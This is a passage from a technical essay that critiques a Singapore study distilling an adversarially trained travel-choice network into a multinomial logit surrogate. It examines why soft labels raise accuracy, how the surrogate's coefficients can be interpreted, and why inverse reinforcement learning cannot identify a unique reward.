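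At $\alpha=0$ the surrogate learns only from hard labels, which makes it an ordinary MNL, and its score in the table differs from the MNL's by just 0.001. At $\alpha=1$ the soft labels raise its score by 0.025, which closes about 46 percent of the 0.054 gap to the policy network. With 160 coefficients, the surrogate then scores level with the behaviour-cloning network.

The gain is probably too large to come from which people happened to be in the test set. If accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess, the average over 4,387 people would have a standard error of 0.003. The difference between 0.750 and 0.775 is about eight times that, but the difference between 0.773 and 0.775 is too small to distinguish from chance.

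Liang and colleagues also scored the simulated days by edit distance and BLEU, which penalize timing errors less than accuracy does. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. *BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the short runs in one sequence also occur in the other. Suppose a person travels for half an hour to work and half an hour back, and the simulated day is correct except that everything happens an hour late. Twelve quarter-hours disagree, so accuracy is 0.875. The edit distance is 8, because deleting four quarter-hours at home in the morning and adding four in the evening corrects the sequence. BLEU is 1, the maximum, because both days contain exactly the same short runs. BLEU therefore doesn't penalize the delay, which would matter to a planner who wants to know how crowded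 the trains are at 8 a.m.

### What an MNL can learn from soft labels

Liang and colleagues attribute the surrogate's improvement to the richer information in soft labels. This explanation fits a neural student better than an MNL. A neural student can learn from the difference between two people who both left home at 7 but had soft labels of 0.3 and 0.9 for leaving. By the first-order condition, an MNL's fit depends on the labels $t_{ia}$ only through the totals $T_{ak}=\sum_i x_{ik}\,t_{ia}$, one for each feature and action. The Singapore surrogate's fit therefore depends on just 160 numbers computed from the labels of 1.7 million states.

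Suppose that the two people who left at 7 also have identical values on all of the surrogate's features. Their soft labels for leaving, 0.3 and 0.9, add 1.2 to the relevant totals. Two labels of 0.6 would add the same amount, so the fit would not change. In a large group of such people, the fit would also stay the same if the analyst replaced every soft label with a hard one and 60 percent of the group had left.

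A network is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies of real choices. For example, people would leave home in about 30 percent of the states where it gives leaving a probability of 0.3. A weaker condition matters for the surrogate: whether the network's probabilities are right on average for each feature and action. If they were, the network's 160 totals would equal the survey's apart from chance, and the surrogate at $\alpha=1$ would be nearly the same model as at $\alpha=0$, scoring about 0.750. It scored 0.775, which implies that the totals differ, assuming the fitting converged and used no penalty on large coefficients.

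If the network had imitated the survey perfectly, its probabilities would have been no better as labels than the survey's recorded choices. A policy that produces every combination of state and action as often as the survey does also matches the share of people choosing each action in each state, because that share is the frequency of the combination divided by the frequency of the state. Its totals would therefore equal the survey's. So the soft labels helped either because the network smoothed out chance errors in the survey's totals, or because it departs systematically from the survey in a way that raises accuracy.

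### How much noise was there to remove?

The usual argument for soft labels is that they reduce variance. Suppose the true probability of leaving home in some state is 0.3. A hard label is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A soft label of 0.3 has no variance. Among $n$ independent cases, the share who leave has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/n}$, which is 0.046 for 100 cases and 0.0046 for 10,000. A student model trained on the true probabilities avoids this error.

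A real teacher network can only estimate the true choice probabilities. In Singapore the network learned from the same 17,549 people as the surrogate, so its probabilities contain no further evidence about the city's residents. But it can pool similar states, which reduces noise but may introduce bias. If the network gives a probability of 0.25 where the truth is 0.3, its squared error is 0.0025 no matter how many people the survey covers. The variance of the observed share falls to 0.0025 at 84 cases. In this example, the soft labels are therefore closer to the truth on average than the hard labels only when there are fewer than 84 cases.

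The survey is far beyond that point for most features. The training set contains 140,392 quarter-hours between 6 and 8 a.m. If each had a variance of 0.21 and all were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.0012. A person's successive choices may not be independent, but even if each person counted only once, the standard error would be 0.0035. The network's average would have to be within a few thousandths of the true value to be more accurate than the survey's.

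Noise also has little effect on the fit as a whole. With one action as the base, the surrogate has 128 free coefficients. Under a standard large-sample approximation, estimating $m$ coefficients from $n$ cases adds $m/2n$ to the expected loss per case. This comes to 0.00004 per quarter-hour, or 0.004 if a person's entire day carried no more information than a single choice. For comparison, the entropy of a 0.7/0.3 choice is 0.61. Noise could still matter for a feature that applies to only a few dozen people, but removing it seems unlikely to raise accuracy across the whole population by 0.025.

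### Overconfidence and sampled days

The other possibility is that the network is overconfident and that the accuracy measure rewards this. No one has tested it on the Singapore models, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that people with a certain profile choose action $a$ with probability $p_a$, and a model samples it with probability $q_a$. The sampled action matches the real one with probability

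$$A=\sum_a p_a q_a$$

If the true split between two actions is 0.8 and 0.2, a model with those probabilities matches the observed action 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. An overconfident model with 0.9 and 0.1 matches it 74 percent of the time, and one that always picks the more likely action matches it 80 percent of the time. Since the match rate $A$ is linear in the model's probabilities, a model can always raise it by moving probability to the most common action, so the model with the highest $A$ gives everyone with the same profile the same typical day.

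A little overconfidence is enough to produce a gain like the surrogate's. Suppose that 80 percent of people with some profile spend ten hours away from home and the other 20 percent stay in all day. A simulated person's choice to go out or stay in then determines 40 of the day's 96 quarter-hours. If 90 percent of the simulated people go out instead of 80, the match rate in those 40 quarter-hours rises from 0.68 to 0.74, and accuracy over the whole day rises by 0.06 × 40/96, or 0.025.

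An error of this kind would also pass from the network to the surrogate. If all the departures fall within two hours, a leaving probability of about 0.18 in each quarter-hour sends out 80 percent of people, and 0.25 sends out 90 percent. The increase would noticeably raise the network's average probability of travel in those hours for people with the profile. The surrogate reproduces such averages for each of its features, so it would also send out too many people.

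There is some reason to expect adversarial training to produce overconfidence. When the reward network is as good as possible, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ equals the log of the ratio between the real and simulated frequencies of a pair. The policy's average reward is then minus the KL divergence from the simulated frequencies to the real ones. Behaviour cloning minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, so the two methods give different compromises when a policy cannot match every state. Suppose people face a one-step choice and leave with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.99 in another. The states are equally common, and the policy has to use the same probability in both. Behaviour cloning would give the average, 0.795. The reverse divergence averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.924. Whenever the true probabilities lie on the same side of one half, the reverse divergence gives a probability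 at least as far from one half as their average.

Still, a policy network with thousands of weights may rarely need such compromises, and the $-\ln\pi$ term in its reward discourages overconfidence. The surrogate's gain also has a more favourable explanation. The ordinary MNL is fitted to predict the next quarter-hour from a real state, so its errors may accumulate when it simulates a whole day. The network's averages could shift the coefficients in a way that reduces this accumulation, though partly by luck, because the adversarial training corrected the network's own simulations, not the surrogate's.

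Edit distance and BLEU do not resolve this question. The average edit distance over pairs of simulated and real days is also linear in the probabilities the model gives to whole days, so repeating some single day for everyone with the same profile again achieves the best expected score. The same holds for BLEU if the analyst scores each pair of days separately and averages the scores.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

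The easiest first check would be to compare the network's 160 totals with the survey's. Chance errors in the survey should follow no pattern and be at most a few thousandths for common features. An overconfident network would assign too high a probability to leaving home at times and in groups where most people go out, and too low a probability where most people stay in.

A more decisive test would be to simulate every held-out person's day twice. Let $B=\sum_a q_a^2$ be the probability that two simulated days agree in a given quarter-hour. A perfectly calibrated model has $A=B$, because a simulated day is then as similar to another simulated day as it is to the real one. If the simulated days agree with each other more often than with the real days, the model is too confident. The two numbers also combine into a score that does not reward overconfidence:

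$$2A-B=\sum_a p_a^2-\sum_a(p_a-q_a)^2$$

Only the last sum depends on the model, and it is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right. For the 0.8/0.2 split, the correct probabilities score 0.68, overconfident probabilities of 0.9/0.1 score 0.66, and always choosing the more likely action scores 0.60, which is the reverse of their order by accuracy.

Going from hard to soft labels raised the published accuracy $A$ by 0.025, so the score improves only if $B$ rises by less than 0.050 in the second simulation. In the example of the people who are out for ten hours, $B$ rises by 0.058, so that improvement in accuracy would come from a worse model. For the policy network compared with the ordinary MNL, the limit is 0.110. If the soft-label surrogate stayed below its limit, its days would be more realistic and not just more typical, whether because of less noise or less accumulation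 of errors. Tran and colleagues recommend checking the timing and duration of activities as well as the feasibility of complete days. An overconfident model would probably produce too little variation between people's departure times.

Using a different teacher would test whether soft labels help in general or whether the adversarial training matters. Liang and colleagues could label the same states with the behaviour-cloning network they already have. Its training loss pushes its average probabilities towards the survey's, so an MNL fitted to its soft labels should score close to 0.750. If that MNL also scored 0.775, the explanation based on the adversarial teacher's errors would be doubtful.

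How to handle an overconfident teacher depends on the surrogate's purpose. If the surrogate will be used to forecast travel, it makes sense to recalibrate the teacher's probabilities against real choices before using them as labels, or to fit the MNL directly to the survey. Recalibration would be a mistake when the goal is to explain the network, because the surrogate should then describe the network's behaviour, including its overconfidence.

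## What can be read off the coefficients?

Only differences between scores affect the surrogate's probabilities, so a single coefficient has no meaning on its own. Liang and colleagues print a coefficient for each of the five actions without naming a base action, which makes their table easy to misread.

### Only differences between actions matter

The first column below gives the surrogate's coefficients for women, with men as the comparison group. The surrogate adds these numbers to the scores of a woman's five actions. Each of the other columns is the first column with one constant added to every number. Using it instead would change all five scores by the same amount, so every probability would stay the same.

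| Action | As published | Minus 0.1 | Travel as base | Home as base | Centred on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.049 | −0.051 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.124 |
| Work | −0.188 | −0.288 | −0.055 | −0.237 | −0.113 |
| School | −0.222 | −0.322 | −0.089 | −0.271 | −0.147 |
| Other | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.192 |
| Travel | −0.133 | −0.233 | 0 | −0.182 | −0.058 |

The coefficient for home is positive as published and negative after the subtraction, so we can't infer from its sign whether women tend to stay at home. The difference between the home and travel coefficients, however, is 0.182 in every column. Economists call a quantity *identified* if the probabilities determine it, and the convention that selects one column a *normalisation*. The most common normalisation uses a base action, though TFResource notes that any single constraint per feature will do.

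Naming a base removes the ambiguity, but a coefficient's sign can still change with the choice of base. The manual entry for Stata's *mlogit* models the health insurance of 616 Americans with depression. The coefficient of "nonwhite" for being uninsured is 0.378 when ordinary fee-for-service insurance is the base and −0.283 when prepaid plans are the base. The uninsured share is nearly the same in the two groups, at 7.3 percent of white and 7.4 percent of nonwhite respondents. Both signs are correct because nonwhite respondents chose fee-for-service insurance less often and prepaid plans more often.

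If the labels don't determine the level of a row of coefficients, the training procedure must. The slopes of the loss with respect to the five scores, $q_a-p_a$, sum to zero, so a step of plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of a feature's coefficients across actions. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a conservation law, under which the sum keeps its starting value throughout training in idealised gradient descent. The women's coefficients sum to −0.377, which comes from the starting values or the optimiser and contains no information about women.

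### Complete sets of dummy variables

Even with a base action, different coefficients can produce the same scores. A *dummy variable* equals one in the states it describes and zero in all others. The Singapore surrogate has a dummy for each of the five current activities and each of the twelve two-hour slots, but no separate intercept. Every state has exactly one current activity and one slot. An analyst could therefore add 1 to travel's coefficients for all five activities and subtract 1 from its coefficients for all twelve slots without changing travel's score in any state.

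This means that even the difference between travel and home in the row for 6 to 8 a.m. is arbitrary. The change in that difference from one slot to another is identified:

$$(\beta_{\text{travel},\,6\text{–}8}-\beta_{\text{home},\,6\text{–}8})-(\beta_{\text{travel},\,2\text{–}4}-\beta_{\text{home},\,2\text{–}4})$$

The difference between the coefficients for the early-morning slot and the later one gives the change in the log-odds of leaving home between those slots, with all other features held fixed. To make such comparisons visible, modelers usually drop one dummy from each set and add an intercept, so that every remaining coefficient is relative to the dropped category. This step is unnecessary for gender because men are already the omitted category.

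Choosing a base action reduces the 160 printed coefficients to 128, and removing the overlap between activities and time slots leaves at most 124 independent ones.

### Odds ratios between feasible actions

Travel is the natural base for this table because it is the only action the mask never removes. Someone at home, at work, at school or in another activity chooses between staying and travelling, so the relevant difference is the travel coefficient minus the coefficient of the current activity.

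Raising $e$ to the power of such a difference gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds. The odds of leaving home, for example, are the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying. For women at home the difference is −0.133 − 0.049 = −0.182, so their odds of leaving in the next quarter-hour are $e^{-0.182}=0.83$ times those of men in otherwise identical states. The ratio is 0.78 for leaving an "other" activity, 1.06 for leaving work and 1.09 for leaving school. In the surrogate, women are therefore less likely than men to leave home or an "other" activity but more likely to leave work or school, which the published travel coefficient of −0.133 does not show on its own.

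Employment makes a larger difference. According to the surrogate, full-time workers' odds of leaving home are about 1.72 times those of part-time workers, and their odds of leaving work are 0.68 times those of part-time workers. This is what one would expect of people with longer working days.

The same coefficients also apply to arrivals. The surrogate has one full-time coefficient per action and no interaction with the current activity, so working full-time changes the log-odds of travel against home by the same amount wherever the person is. For someone already travelling, choosing home over travel means arriving home instead of continuing the trip. The odds of arriving home rather than travelling for another quarter-hour are therefore 1/1.72, or 0.58, times as high for full-time workers. Their odds of arriving at work rather than continuing to travel are 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as high.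 If the network had full-time workers both leave home sooner and get home sooner, the surrogate could not represent it.

This double duty matters for one of the study's conclusions. Liang and colleagues conclude that longer stays favour travel, and travel's coefficient on the duration of the current activity is indeed positive, at 2.191. But the coefficient for "other" is larger, at 3.669. For someone in an "other" activity, the difference is

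$$2.191-3.669=-1.478$$

so the longer they have been there, the less likely the surrogate is to have them leave.

The network may really behave this way. "Other" covers both quick errands and long evenings out. Suppose half of these visits have a 50 percent chance of ending in each quarter-hour and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The overall chance of leaving is then 27.5 percent in the first quarter-hour but about 8 percent after an hour, because most of the remaining visits are long. A policy that cannot distinguish the two kinds of visit should learn that pattern. The negative difference could also come from the surrogate's form. People who have been travelling for a long time are probably close to arriving, and the fit can capture this only by raising the duration coefficients of the destinations relative to travel. The surrogate then applies the same coefficients to people who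 are already at those destinations. Giving duration a separate coefficient for each current activity would remove this distortion and show whether the network really behaves this way.

The size of the effect is also unclear, because the preprint doesn't state the unit of duration. An extra hour multiplies the odds of leaving by 0.23 if the unit is an hour, but by 0.94 if it is a day. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, suggests multiplying a coefficient by the typical variation in its feature and comparing the result with 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.72 in the odds. In a table of this kind, the check applies to the difference between two actions' coefficients, and it also requires knowing the unit.

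"Odds ratio" is a loose term for an exponentiated coefficient when someone who is travelling has five available actions. Stata's term for models with more than two outcomes is "relative-risk ratio", because the coefficient compares one outcome with the base outcome, not with all the alternatives together. In the insurance example, the relative-risk ratio for prepaid plans against fee-for-service insurance is 1.94, while the true odds ratio for having a prepaid plan against not having one is 1.83.

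### Coefficients for impossible actions

The table pairs five current activities with five next actions, giving 25 coefficients. The mask permits 13 of these pairs: staying in any of the five activities, leaving four of them to travel, and arriving at those four. Their coefficients lie between −2.1 and 3.8. The other 12 pairs, such as going straight from home to work, have coefficients between −9.5 and −16.3. These large negative values more likely reflect the rule that people must travel between activities than a strong aversion among Singaporeans to going to work from home.

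The mask produces zero probabilities, which no finite score can match, so lowering these coefficients always improves the fit a little. Small describes the same problem in ordinary surveys. If every high-income household in a sample owns a car, the likelihood keeps increasing as the coefficient of high income grows.

Lowering an impossible action's score soon stops improving the fit noticeably. All else equal, an impossible action scored 9.5 below a permitted one has a probability of about 1 in 13,000, and one scored 16.3 below has a probability of about 1 in 12 million. Gould's *Convergence of maximum likelihood estimators* describes the likelihood as a nearly flat ridge that rises gently forever, and treats a coefficient of about 30 as infinite in practice. A program that stops when the loss settles will stop much earlier than one that stops when the coefficients do.

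One can estimate how fast the coefficient falls under plain gradient descent. Let $\beta$ be the coefficient for going from home to work. Its slope is the average of $q-p$ over all states, with states away from home counting as zero. Since $p=0$ at home and $q$ is roughly proportional to $e^{\beta}$, the coefficient changes at a rate

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx -c\,e^{\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta(t)\approx-\ln(ct)$$

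where $t$ measures the amount of training and $c$ depends on how common the state is and on the other scores. Each further drop of 1 requires about 2.7 times as much training in total. Going from −9.5 to −16.3 would take about 900 times as much. So a coefficient of −16 does not represent a more impossible action than one of −10. The gap depends on the optimiser, the stopping point and how often the state occurs.

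The table also suggests that Liang and colleagues used an optimiser such as Adam. At home, work, school and other activities, three of the five actions are impossible. Their coefficients sum to −28.5 or less, while those of the two permitted actions sum to at most 7.6, so each of these four rows sums to less than −20. By the conservation law of Kunin and colleagues, plain gradient descent would have kept each sum at its starting value, which is normally close to zero. Adam doesn't preserve the sum, because it scales the step for each coefficient separately.

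The surrogate also seems to have been fitted without the mask. If its softmax had left out the impossible actions, these 12 coefficients would not have affected any probability. Their gradients would have been zero, so they would have stayed near their starting values unless a penalty shrank them.

Coefficients that grow without limit need not make the rest of the table unusable. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) analyses gradient descent when perfect prediction is possible for only part of the data. The coefficients approach a fixed vector plus an ever-growing multiple of one direction, so some combinations converge while others keep growing. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) covers the case where perfect prediction is possible for all the data. In that case, only the direction of the coefficient vector converges, and using Adam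 changes which direction it approaches. Gould says the finite coefficients are still correct in theory but may be less accurate in practice, and recommends removing the infinite ones before reporting results. For a travel surrogate, this means applying the mask during fitting and printing a dash in the 12 impossible cells, which leaves at most 112 independent coefficients.

### Marginal effects

The change in probability implied by an odds ratio depends on the starting probability. Suppose a part-time worker at home has a 0.3 probability of leaving at 7 a.m. Multiplying the odds by 1.72 gives a full-time worker a probability of 0.42. If the part-time worker's probability is 0.001 at 3 a.m., the same ratio gives the full-time worker a probability of only 0.0017.

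A *marginal effect* is the rate at which an action's probability changes as a feature increases. Write $b_j$ for the feature's coefficient in action $j$. Since $\ln P_j=V_j-\ln\sum_k e^{V_k}$, differentiating with respect to the feature gives

$$\frac{\partial P_j}{\partial x}=P_j\Big(b_j-\sum_k P_k b_k\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the available actions. The probability rises if the action's coefficient is above the probability-weighted average and falls if it is below. Adding a constant to all the coefficients raises the average by the same constant, so marginal effects don't depend on the normalisation. They sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one.

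The average changes from state to state, so the sign of a marginal effect can change too. For a feature like gender, which has no values between zero and one, TFResource recommends calculating the probabilities at both values and taking the difference. Suppose a man travelling in the evening has a 0.4 probability of still travelling in the next quarter-hour, 0.4 of arriving home and 0.2 of arriving at an "other" activity. With the published coefficients, a woman in the same state has a 0.35 probability of still travelling. If the man is instead travelling in the morning, with a 0.4 probability of still travelling, 0.4 of arriving at work and 0.2 of arriving at school, the woman's probability of still travelling is 0.42. The coefficients are the same in both cases, but the effect on travel changes sign because the alternatives are different. Among the available actions, the one with the highest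 coefficient always gains probability and the one with the lowest always loses it, while the others can do either.

A marginal effect depends on the probabilities in a particular state as well as on the coefficients, so a table of coefficients is not enough to determine how much a feature matters across the population. The analyst has to calculate the effect in each state and average the results over a stated set, such as all survey states in which people are at home between 6 and 8 a.m. Averaging over the whole day would include many night-time states in which hardly anything affects the probability of leaving.

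### Elasticities

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an action's probability when a feature increases by one percent. Dividing the marginal effect by $P_j$ and multiplying by $x$ gives

$$E_j=x\Big(b_j-\sum_k P_k b_k\Big)$$

An example from TFResource shows how far an elasticity can be from the coefficient. A commuter with a household income of $50,000 drives alone with probability 0.569, shares a ride with probability 0.345 and takes public transport with probability 0.085. The income coefficients, per thousand dollars, are 0.008 for driving alone, 0.006 for sharing a ride and zero for public transport, the base. Their average, weighted by the choice probabilities, is 0.0066. The income elasticities are 0.07 for driving alone, −0.03 for sharing a ride and −0.33 for public transport. Higher income makes this commuter slightly less likely to share a ride, even though the coefficient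 for sharing is positive. With driving alone as the base, the coefficients become 0, −0.002 and −0.008, but the elasticities stay the same.

An elasticity is meaningful only for a quantity with a true zero, such as income or minutes, and not for a category such as sex. Calculating one also requires the feature's value in the unit that the coefficient uses. Many machine-learning programs subtract the mean from each feature and divide by the standard deviation before fitting, and one percent of a rescaled value is not one percent of the original. The duration coefficients in the Singapore table could be used to calculate elasticities if the scaling were known.

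### Trade-off ratios

Economists who fit logit models to travel surveys are often more interested in the ratio of two coefficients than in either one. If a model includes the cost and time of each trip, dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the *value of time*, the amount of money that would offset a small change in travel time. Rescaling all the scores, as a temperature does, leaves this ratio unchanged.

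Small gives an example from the studies that preceded the BART rail system, a model estimated on 771 commuters in the San Francisco area. The coefficient is −0.0201 for a minute in the vehicle, −0.0531 for a minute spent walking, waiting or changing, and −0.0412 for cost divided by the commuter's after-tax wage per minute. Dividing each time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives a value of time of 49 percent of the after-tax wage in the vehicle and 129 percent outside it. For someone who takes home $20 an hour, an hour in the vehicle is as undesirable as paying about $10, and an hour of walking and waiting is as undesirable as paying about $26.

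Coefficients on attributes of the alternatives, such as cost, have meaningful signs, as in McFadden's conditional logit. Adding a constant to the shared cost coefficient would change the scores of expensive and cheap options by different amounts, which would change the choice probabilities. The coefficients for women differ because each action has its own. Adding the same constant to all of them would change every action's score equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, so their signs are meaningful only relative to a reference action.

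Even a value of time, usually the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, depends on what else the model includes. Sifringer and colleagues fitted a logit to a Swiss survey about a proposed underground railway and obtained a time coefficient of −0.0129 and a cost coefficient of −0.0069, a ratio of 1.87. When they added a neural network term based on features that the original model had left out, the ratio fell to 1.11. The direction of the division also needs checking, because their paper lists a "Value of Time" of 0.54 for the first model, which is the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient.

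The Singapore table yields no trade-off ratio of this kind because its features describe the person, the hour and the day so far, not the price or travel time of each action. To estimate a value of time, an analyst would have to give both the network and the surrogate prices and travel times. For the result to apply to real travellers, the model would need a good fit and, according to Tran and colleagues, a correct set of alternatives, a correct utility function, a fixed scale and a way of handling features that are correlated with unobserved causes of the choice. They also warn that elasticities calculated from the unnormalised scores of a machine-learning model may be uninterpretable.

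### The log-sum

The last standard quantity measures how good a whole set of options is for the person choosing. In the random-utility model, the expected utility of the best available action is, apart from a constant, the *log-sum*:

$$\ln\sum_j e^{V_j}$$

The log-sum increases when any option improves, even an unpopular one, because there is some chance that the person will choose it. Dividing the log-sum by the marginal utility of income (the utility of one more dollar) converts it into money. The formula in NYU Stern's *Multinomial Choice Models* adds an unknown constant, so only changes in the log-sum are meaningful.

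For the person who has a 0.3 probability of leaving home at 7 a.m., removing the option to travel would lower the log-sum by $-\ln(1-0.3)$, or 0.36. The calculation needs only the probability, and the normalisation cancels because the person and the moment are the same before and after. If the model also had a fare coefficient of −0.5 per dollar, a dollar would be worth 0.5 units of utility and the loss would be about 71 cents. The Singapore surrogate has no fare coefficient, so the 0.36 cannot be converted to money. It is a welfare loss only if the scores represent what somebody wants, and the fit alone cannot establish that.

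Comparisons of log-sums between people fail even without the conversion to money. Subtracting 0.1 from all the coefficients for women lowers every woman's log-sum by 0.1 without changing her choice probabilities. An analyst could therefore make women appear better or worse off than men by choosing a different column of the first table. The same applies to comparisons between morning and evening, or between a short stay and a long one, because the analyst can shift the coefficients of those features in the same way.

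## Do the coefficients show what the policy is trying to achieve?

In a model of a single choice, an option's score can represent how much a person likes it. Someone making a sequence of choices also has to consider where each option leads. A person may leave home at 7 a.m. because they enjoy the journey or because they have to be at work by 8, and the surrogate's coefficients do not separate the two reasons.

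### Scores include the future

In symbols, with $r(s,a)$ for the immediate reward and $V(s')$ for the value of the next state, the action value is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is a softmax of these values divided by a noise scale $\sigma$, which works like the temperature in distillation. The softmax denominators cancel in the ratio of two probabilities, which leaves

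$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sigma}$$

An MNL surrogate approximates the left-hand side. Its coefficients therefore describe how a feature changes immediate reward and future value together.

Suppose a person receives 1 unit less reward for travelling than for staying at home, but travelling leads to states worth 3 units more. With $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the log-odds of travelling are −1 + 3 = 2, so the person travels with probability 0.88. Travelling has the higher score even though the person dislikes it. Someone who received 2 units more reward for travelling than for staying at home, and whose later states were worth the same either way, would travel with the same probability.

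In the Singapore study, the reward network of Liang and colleagues typically gives its lowest scores to the steps at which people start to travel. In the surrogate, however, the travel coefficient is 1.671 above the home coefficient between 6 and 8 a.m. and 0.388 below it between noon and 2 p.m. Only the change between time slots, 2.059, is identified. It means that, with everything else equal, the odds of leaving home are about 7.8 times as high in the early slot. This is probably because work and school start in the morning, so leaving then takes people to activities they value. The coefficients are not evidence that people like travel itself more in the morning.

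### Hidden shocks or deliberate randomness

Two research fields derived the softmax of action values from different accounts of behaviour. Economists call their version *dynamic discrete choice*, which John Rust developed in 1987 by extending McFadden's model to sequences of decisions. In this version, the MNL's Gumbel errors become shocks to the reward that are drawn anew each period. The person sees each period's shocks before choosing, but the analyst never does.

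Computer scientists call their version *entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent receives a bonus equal to $\sigma$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which gives it a reason to randomise without any shocks.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts produce the same policy. Set $\sigma$ to 1 and let the shocks average zero. In the economists' version, the expected value of the best action is the log-sum, $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. In the other version, the agent picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

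$$\sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a q_a\ln q_a$$

At the maximum, $Q(s,a)-\ln q_a$ must be the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting these probabilities back into the expression gives the log-sum again. Both versions therefore satisfy the equation

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)}\;\Big|\;s,a\Big]$$

For $\gamma$ below 1 this has exactly one bounded solution, so the action values and the policy are the same.

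The entropy comes from the shocks. People who take an unlikely action usually have a large shock in its favour, and the average shock of a chosen action is $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. For the person with a 0.3 probability of leaving home, that is 1.20 for leaving and 0.36 for staying. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 0.61, which is the entropy of a 0.7/0.3 choice.

As Kang notes, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts, but they explain people's choices differently. In one, people value randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it unclear why anyone would. In the other, choices depend on shocks, which can represent ordinary things the survey missed, such as an early meeting.

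### Many rewards fit one policy

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller inverted the log-odds equation to get differences in action values from choice probabilities. If the person at home leaves with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.7, then leaving is worth 0.85 less than staying when $\sigma$ is 1. This *Hotz–Miller inversion* doesn't require knowing the reward, but it yields only differences. A state with five available actions has five unknown rewards and only four differences, so one number per state is missing.

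More data would not supply it. Take any function $c(s)$ of the state and define a new reward:

$$r_c(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')\mid s,a]-c(s)$$

Each step adds the value of $c$ for the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. Over a long sequence only $-c(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The person's actions don't change that amount, so the best policy stays the same. Andrew Ng and co-workers described this technique, called *reward shaping*, in 1999. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add that every reward producing the same policy has this form.

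In the earlier example, let $c$ be 3 in the state that travel leads to and 0 at home. The immediate reward for setting out changes from −1 to 2, and whatever the person does on arrival is worth 3 less. Under the new rewards, the person enjoys travelling instead of disliking it, but all the choice probabilities are the same as before.

If $c$ is the value function $V$ itself, the new reward is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which equals $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ when $\sigma$ is 1. Any policy that gives every available action a nonzero probability is therefore optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. Rawat and Rust use this trivial reward to show that a perfect fit to behaviour is no evidence that an estimated reward is the true one.

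### What the Singapore reward network may have learned

The adversarial training in the Singapore study leads towards the trivial reward. If it succeeds fully, the estimated probability that a step is real, $D=e^f/(e^f+\pi)$, is 0.5 everywhere, so the reward network's score $f$ must equal $\ln\pi$.

Fu, Luo and Levine tried to separate a more useful reward from this score by building it from two parts:

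$$f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ is meant to be the immediate reward and $h$ a shaping term, and each has its own network. Liang and colleagues adopted this structure but call the whole of $f$ the reward function, and their preprint doesn't specify whether its reward plots show $f$ or only $g$.

If the plots show $f$, the main findings about rewards may be findings about probabilities. In most quarter-hours people are far more likely to continue an activity than to leave it, so starting to travel would get a low score even if people didn't mind travelling. The study also finds that the reward for an activity first rises with its duration and then falls, and the probability of continuing the activity might do the same. Average rewards are higher for home, work and school than for "other" activities, most of which end within an hour. School days have the highest total reward, followed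 by regular commuting days and then irregular days. Without discounting, the sum of $\ln\pi$ over a day is the logarithm of the probability of that whole day, so this ranking would show how predictable each type of day is.

If the plots show $g$, the values depend on how training happened to divide $f$ between $g$ and $h$. Both networks also receive the person's characteristics as inputs, so a different division could raise the daily total of $g$ for one group and lower it for another without changing $f$ or the policy. This undermines one of the study's social findings. Liang and colleagues divide people into four groups by daily return and report that women make up 20 percent of the top group but more than 70 percent of the bottom one. They suggest that household duties may not generate socially recognised value. These figures don't establish that women gain less from their days, whichever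 interpretation of the plots is correct.

The reward can also reflect constraints as well as preferences. Setting out on a trip gets a very low reward, and the remaining quarter-hours of the trip get higher ones. The model treats each further quarter-hour on the train as a choice, although a passenger halfway to work cannot decide to have arrived. Tran and colleagues give a similar example, in which an apparent preference for staying at home reflects childcare or a lack of accessible transport. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between inferred utilities and people's actual perceptions remains largely unexplored.

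### Assumptions that determine a reward

The usual way to supply the missing number is to assume that the reward of one *anchor action* is known in every state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published the standard identification result in 2002. It also requires the analyst to know the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. With $\sigma$ equal to 1 and an anchor action $a_0$, rearranging $\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)=Q(s,a_0)-V(s)$ gives

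$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_0]$$

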